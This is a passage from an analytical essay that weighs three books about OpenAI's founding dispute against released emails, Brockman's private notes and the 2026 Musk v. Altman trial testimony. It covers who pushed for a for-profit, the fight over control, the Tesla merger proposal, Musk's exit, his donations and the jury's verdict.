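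Hagey portrays Altman as a promoter who largely believes what he is promoting. She admires his brilliance as a businessman and his gift for making huge projects seem possible, but she also reports complaints from colleagues who thought he misled them. Her account of the split shows him at his most effective. Hao is much less forgiving, although she acknowledges that people's opinions of Altman depend on what they want from him. She said that those who share his vision find him wonderfully persuasive, while those who don't come to feel he has used them. Her example is Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs its rival Anthropic. Amodei first thought Altman agreed with him and later decided that Altman wanted the opposite.

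That observation is a reason for some caution about Hao's own sources. Many of them spoke to her after the board fired Altman in 2023 for not being candid, and after several well-known colleagues left. A former employee who already felt manipulated would readily remember or repeat a story in which Altman manipulated Brockman in 2017. People Hagey found through Altman's family and friends would be inclined to favor Altman.

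Hao is harsher on Altman than Hagey is, but she doesn't side with Musk. She argues that OpenAI grew out of rivalry among very rich men, and that even its nonprofit form was partly tactical, because talk of openness helped it recruit researchers and win goodwill. Hagey also has doubts about the nonprofit. She reports that Michael Moritz, a well-known venture capitalist, thought the form was out of character for Altman, and that Paul Graham, who had chosen Altman to run Y Combinator, thought it was partly a practical necessity while Altman was still running the firm. Neither book therefore supports a simple story in which Altman corrupted a pure charity after Musk left. Hagey focuses mostly on how Altman won the contest, while Hao objects that either winner would have had far too much power.

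## The three accounts set against the emails, the diary and the trial testimony

The record consists of the emails and text messages released in 2024, Brockman's private notes (which Musk's side calls his diary), and the testimony that Brockman, Musk and Altman gave in April and May 2026. The notes are the best guide to what Brockman thought, because he wrote them at the time and for himself. The testimony needs more caution, because the witnesses had a great deal to lose and were describing meetings from almost nine years earlier.

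Each side chose what to publish, and the copies don't always match. In the version OpenAI posted in December 2024, Musk's two replies ending the talks and Altman's reply all carry the same time, 2:17 pm on 20 September 2017. The court file's copy puts Musk's second reply at 3:08 pm and Altman's at 9:17 the next morning. Altman therefore had a night to think before he wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

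A dash in the table means that the excerpts, summaries, interviews and reviews of a book don't answer the question, though the book itself may.

| Question | Isaacson | Hagey | Hao | The record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted a for-profit, and when? | Altman, after the break | OpenAI's leaders, before Musk left | Brockman and Sutskever, before the contest for chief executive | Musk, Brockman and Sutskever by July 2017, Altman by September |
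| How did Brockman and Sutskever choose? | — | Altman persuaded board members that Musk was too difficult | Musk first, then Altman after a private appeal | They nearly accepted Musk's terms, then voiced doubts about both men |
| When did Musk make the Tesla proposal? | 2018 | — | During the contest, in one summary | By early November 2017, and again in early 2018 |
| Why did Musk leave? | To build AI at his own companies | He lost a power struggle | He could not be chief executive | He lost the fight for control, then decided OpenAI would fail |
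| How much did he give? | — | — | About $45 million, in a reader's notes | $38 million, the figure cited at trial |

### Who wanted a for-profit company

Musk had doubts about the nonprofit before it launched. In November 2015 he told Altman that "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company beside a charity, would probably be better. He was mainly objecting to a plan to pay researchers partly in Y Combinator stock, so the email is weak evidence of his aims in 2017. But he clearly didn't object in principle to having a company alongside the charity.

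By July 2017 Musk was open to changing OpenAI's structure. He met Brockman on 13 July to discuss a merger with Cerebras, a chip start-up, and the conversation turned to whether OpenAI should remain a nonprofit. Brockman told Zilis afterwards that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk. Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans as "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018 and later a government project. When OpenAI's program beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota 2 on 11 August, Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step.

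Brockman also took notes on a call in September. Musk's lawyers later quoted a few words from them as evidence that Musk wanted OpenAI to remain philanthropic. In the longer extract that OpenAI published, Musk asked how to move from a nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that is also a "B-corp or C-corp". He wanted the nonprofit to survive "in some form", and said he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman brought it up. Within days or weeks, Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, had registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

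Isaacson's order of events is therefore misleading. Altman did create the company OpenAI formed in 2019, but Musk had helped plan a for-profit more than a year earlier. The founders fell out over control of it before Musk proposed a merger with Tesla. Hagey and Hao have the order right.

Musk changed his position on 20 September, when he told the others to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". His agreement to a for-profit under his control did not commit him to supporting one that he would not control. But he did not consistently support keeping OpenAI a nonprofit. According to OpenAI, in mid-January 2018 he supported raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, which would have involved a for-profit subsidiary. He had turned against the idea by the end of the month.

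Musk also knew about the capped-profit plan before it was announced. In March 2018 Zilis told him that Altman was working on investments with returns capped, at that stage, at 50 times the sum invested. A year later Altman sent him a draft of the capped-profit announcement five days before publishing it. OpenAI says Musk's only feedback was to ask it to state that he had no financial interest in the company.

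### Musk or Altman

On 28 August 2017 Zilis sent Musk a list of seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to settle. They would not accept any arrangement that left one person with absolute control of AGI. They were happy for Musk to have more control if he gave the company more time, but not if he gave it less. Musk answered seven minutes later: "This is very annoying. Please encourage them to go start a company."

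The founders also met in late August at Musk's mansion in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco. According to WIRED's report of Brockman's testimony, *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Musk had given Brockman and Sutskever new Tesla Model 3s beforehand, and Brockman thought Musk wanted them "to feel indebted to him in some way". TechCrunch's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports that Sutskever had commissioned a painting of a Tesla as a present in return. According to AFP's report in The Nightly, *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*, Brockman testified that Musk stormed out when the others refused him absolute control, and that he feared Musk would hit him.

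Brockman was a defendant, and the scene he described helped his side. Even if he remembered it perfectly, the scene did not end the negotiations. On 13 September Musk wrote to Sutskever that he had "a really good feeling about this".

By then Musk's terms were fairly specific. Zilis had reported that he was nearly immovable on holding 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. OpenAI says he told the others that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. Isaacson's evidence that Musk is sincere about Mars makes the $80 billion claim easier to believe, but Isaacson's published account of the break doesn't connect Mars with OpenAI.

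In his September email Musk proposed that he appoint four directors through his investment round, while Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three seats. He would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes, which he called his minimum comfort level. But a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two members of a seven-person board could block a newcomer. Musk's four appointees could therefore have stopped the board from growing and preserved his majority.

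Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been about to make a final commitment when they realised they had made a mistake. They feared that Musk would keep "absolute control of the company despite current intent to the contrary". He had told them that he hated being a chief executive but needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge.

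They criticised Altman too, saying that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive and that his reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was "truly your primary motivation" and how it fitted with his political goals. The question about politics was reasonable, because Altman had recently thought about running for governor. According to *Evidence exhibits elon musk sam altman openai trial*, a list of trial exhibits, Altman suggested in 2015 that whoever ran the laboratory "probably shouldn't be on the governance board", and Musk agreed. Two years later each of them wanted to run the company, and Musk's plan gave Altman a board seat as well.

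Musk replied nine minutes after Sutskever sent the email. He said he had been "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup" and that the discussions were over.

This exchange supports part of Hao's account. Brockman and Sutskever had been ready to accept Musk and ignore the issue of who would control AGI, and they credited Altman with having "stood his ground" on it. The objection that Hao attributes to Altman probably did come from him. But Brockman and Sutskever also asked to meet both men that day and said they might lose both, so the email was not a decision to make Altman chief executive. Altman did not act as if he had just won, either. Two days later Zilis told Musk that Altman had lost a lot of trust in Brockman and Sutskever, had found them "childish at times", and was taking ten days away to decide how much he wanted to work with them.

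Hagey's version, in which Altman argues that Musk is too difficult to work with, has less support. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk, "We really want to work with you." But they could hardly have said anything else in a letter meant to keep him, and they had heard warnings about him. OpenAI says that when Musk asked them to check references, one person who had worked closely with him told them he tended to vilify people who quit.

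Hao has since said that the trial bore out her findings. Brockman's testimony did confirm that Musk and Altman were competing for the others' support, as she described. Her own discovery, that a private appeal from Altman changed Brockman's mind, is harder to confirm. Altman plainly resisted Musk, but the published emails don't include what he told Brockman alone. Brockman also had his own reasons. In a September 2017 diary entry quoted in the judge's January order (Fortune, 2026), he wrote: "This is the only chance we have to get out from Elon." He went on to wonder what would take him to $1 billion.

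### The Tesla proposal

Musk had raised the merger with Tesla by early November 2017. OpenAI says that some weeks after the talks collapsed, he called the failure of the for-profit a happy accident, because it could never have raised enough money, and began pressing for the merger instead. In his notes for 6 November, Brockman recorded Sutskever's reluctance to make Tesla their only strategy and wrote that "we prefer the non-profit to tesla". Isaacson dates the proposal to 2018, which is too late for the first one, but Musk did return to the idea that winter.

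By OpenAI's account, Musk offered a budget of $1 billion straight away, increasing exponentially afterwards. Karpathy, then Tesla's director of AI, made the fullest written argument for OpenAI joining Tesla on 31 January 2018. He told Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not reach the scale to compete with Google. If it joined Tesla, its researchers could help finish the self-driving software, which he thought might work in two or three years. Tesla could then sell many more cars and trucks and use the revenue to pay for AI research. Musk forwarded this to Brockman and Sutskever overnight, adding that Tesla was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google".

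Isaacson is right, then, that Musk saw the merger as a way to rescue OpenAI as well as to help Tesla. But under Karpathy's plan the researchers would work on cars first, and the money for AGI would come later if the cars sold. Brockman and Sutskever had already warned in September, when they discussed buying Cerebras through Tesla, that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' return did not match OpenAI's mission. The merger also would not have resolved their worry about control, since Musk already ran Tesla.

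### Why Musk left

Musk stayed on the board for five months after he ended the talks, so losing the contest can't be the whole explanation. According to OpenAI, in October he asked for two more board seats and asked Brockman and Sutskever to promise not to quit for a time or poach staff. They never agreed. By 6 November Brockman was writing that "the true answer is that we want him out". He and Sutskever considered removing Musk, but Sutskever felt it would be morally wrong.

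The final break came quickly. On the afternoon of 31 January, hours before he made his case for Tesla, Karpathy sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading AI conference, which showed Google far ahead with 83. Musk wrote to the other founders 42 minutes later that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Paper counts were a poor measure, as Karpathy acknowledged, and Brockman replied that OpenAI didn't encourage its researchers to write papers. But Musk had feared Google since before OpenAI existed, and the figures probably just confirmed what he already thought.

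In the same email Musk said he would either become much more involved or "drop to near zero". He refused to be in a position where "the perception of my influence and time doesn't match the reality". He seems to have believed that OpenAI would fail and to have not wanted his name on a failing laboratory that other people ran. His pessimism looks sincere, because in December 2018, ten months after leaving, he still put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at zero, "Not 1%".

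The conflict of interest officially cited for Musk's departure was real, but it resulted largely from his own decision. OpenAI says that at his farewell meeting on 20 February he told staff to pursue their own path to billions of dollars while he worked on AI at Tesla, the only place he thought could fund it. Isaacson describes this last stage fairly well, but Hagey and Hao better explain why Musk and the others had stopped trusting one another by then.

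Hao's remark that Musk was "muscled out a little bit" describes what Brockman wanted in November better than what happened in February. According to AI Directory, Brockman testified that Musk left voluntarily. Musk was also slow to complete the formalities. In late March, Zilis had to tell him that he was still technically a director and needed to send a one-line, back-dated resignation.

### How much he gave

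Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI put Musk's donations at $38 million and told the court it had spent the money "exactly as intended". Christopher Wink's notes on Hao's book give about $45 million, close to the upper limit OpenAI published in March 2024. The two figures may differ partly because of what each includes. Brockman testified that after Musk stopped his regular donations, Musk kept paying for offices that OpenAI shared with Neuralink until 2020.

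The $100 million that Semafor reported is very hard to reconcile with the nonprofit's financial accounts. It would be three-quarters of the $133.2 million that the nonprofit received from 2016 to 2020, whereas $38 million is 29 per cent. Musk did contribute a much larger share early on. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November 2017 that he hadn't expected to be "70% of the cash contributions", and that people whose names were on OpenAI's website had given nothing.

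Musk announced on 20 September 2017, five months before he resigned, that he would stop funding OpenAI. By OpenAI's account, he had not resumed by November, so the other founders were weighing his terms while he withheld his donations. Semafor also reported, incorrectly, that the money stopped after he left.

### Musk's case and the verdict

Musk told the jury, "It is not okay to steal a charity", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Testifies He’s Suing OpenAI to Stop Altman’s ‘Looting’* (2026). His best evidence came from Brockman's notes of November 2017. Brockman wrote that he and the others could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He predicted that Musk would "correctly" say they "weren't honest with him in the end", because they still wanted a for-profit. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt"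 to convert the nonprofit without Musk.

OpenAI replies that Musk's lawyers took these lines out of context. It says Brockman and Sutskever were deciding whether to accept Musk's October terms, and did not accept because they thought it would be deceptive to do so and then form a company without his approval. OpenAI adds that they had told Musk and his staff that they preferred a B-corp. In the longer extract, Brockman also drafts an alternative answer, saying that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went.

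The context changes the first quotation, which in full reads like a decision not to make a promise. It changes the second much less, because Brockman still says there that Musk would be *correct* to call them dishonest. OpenAI denies only that anyone told Musk they had accepted his terms. Zilis had written to him on 22 September that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit, and Fortune reports that Altman and Brockman assured him in November that it would remain one. Musk therefore had good reason to think the matter was settled. By January, Brockman was promising only to "try our best to remain a non-profit".

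The dates are also a problem for Musk. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law, told Fortune that a donor generally has to prove that someone lied to him when he made the gift. Musk had stopped his regular donations before Brockman wrote the November notes, so the notes can't show that a lie in November led to those donations. Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, the claim that Altman and Brockman had wrongly profited from the change.

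On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claims. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Decoder (2026) reported that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, so the result does not settle whose history is right.

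Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The judge had said a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December.
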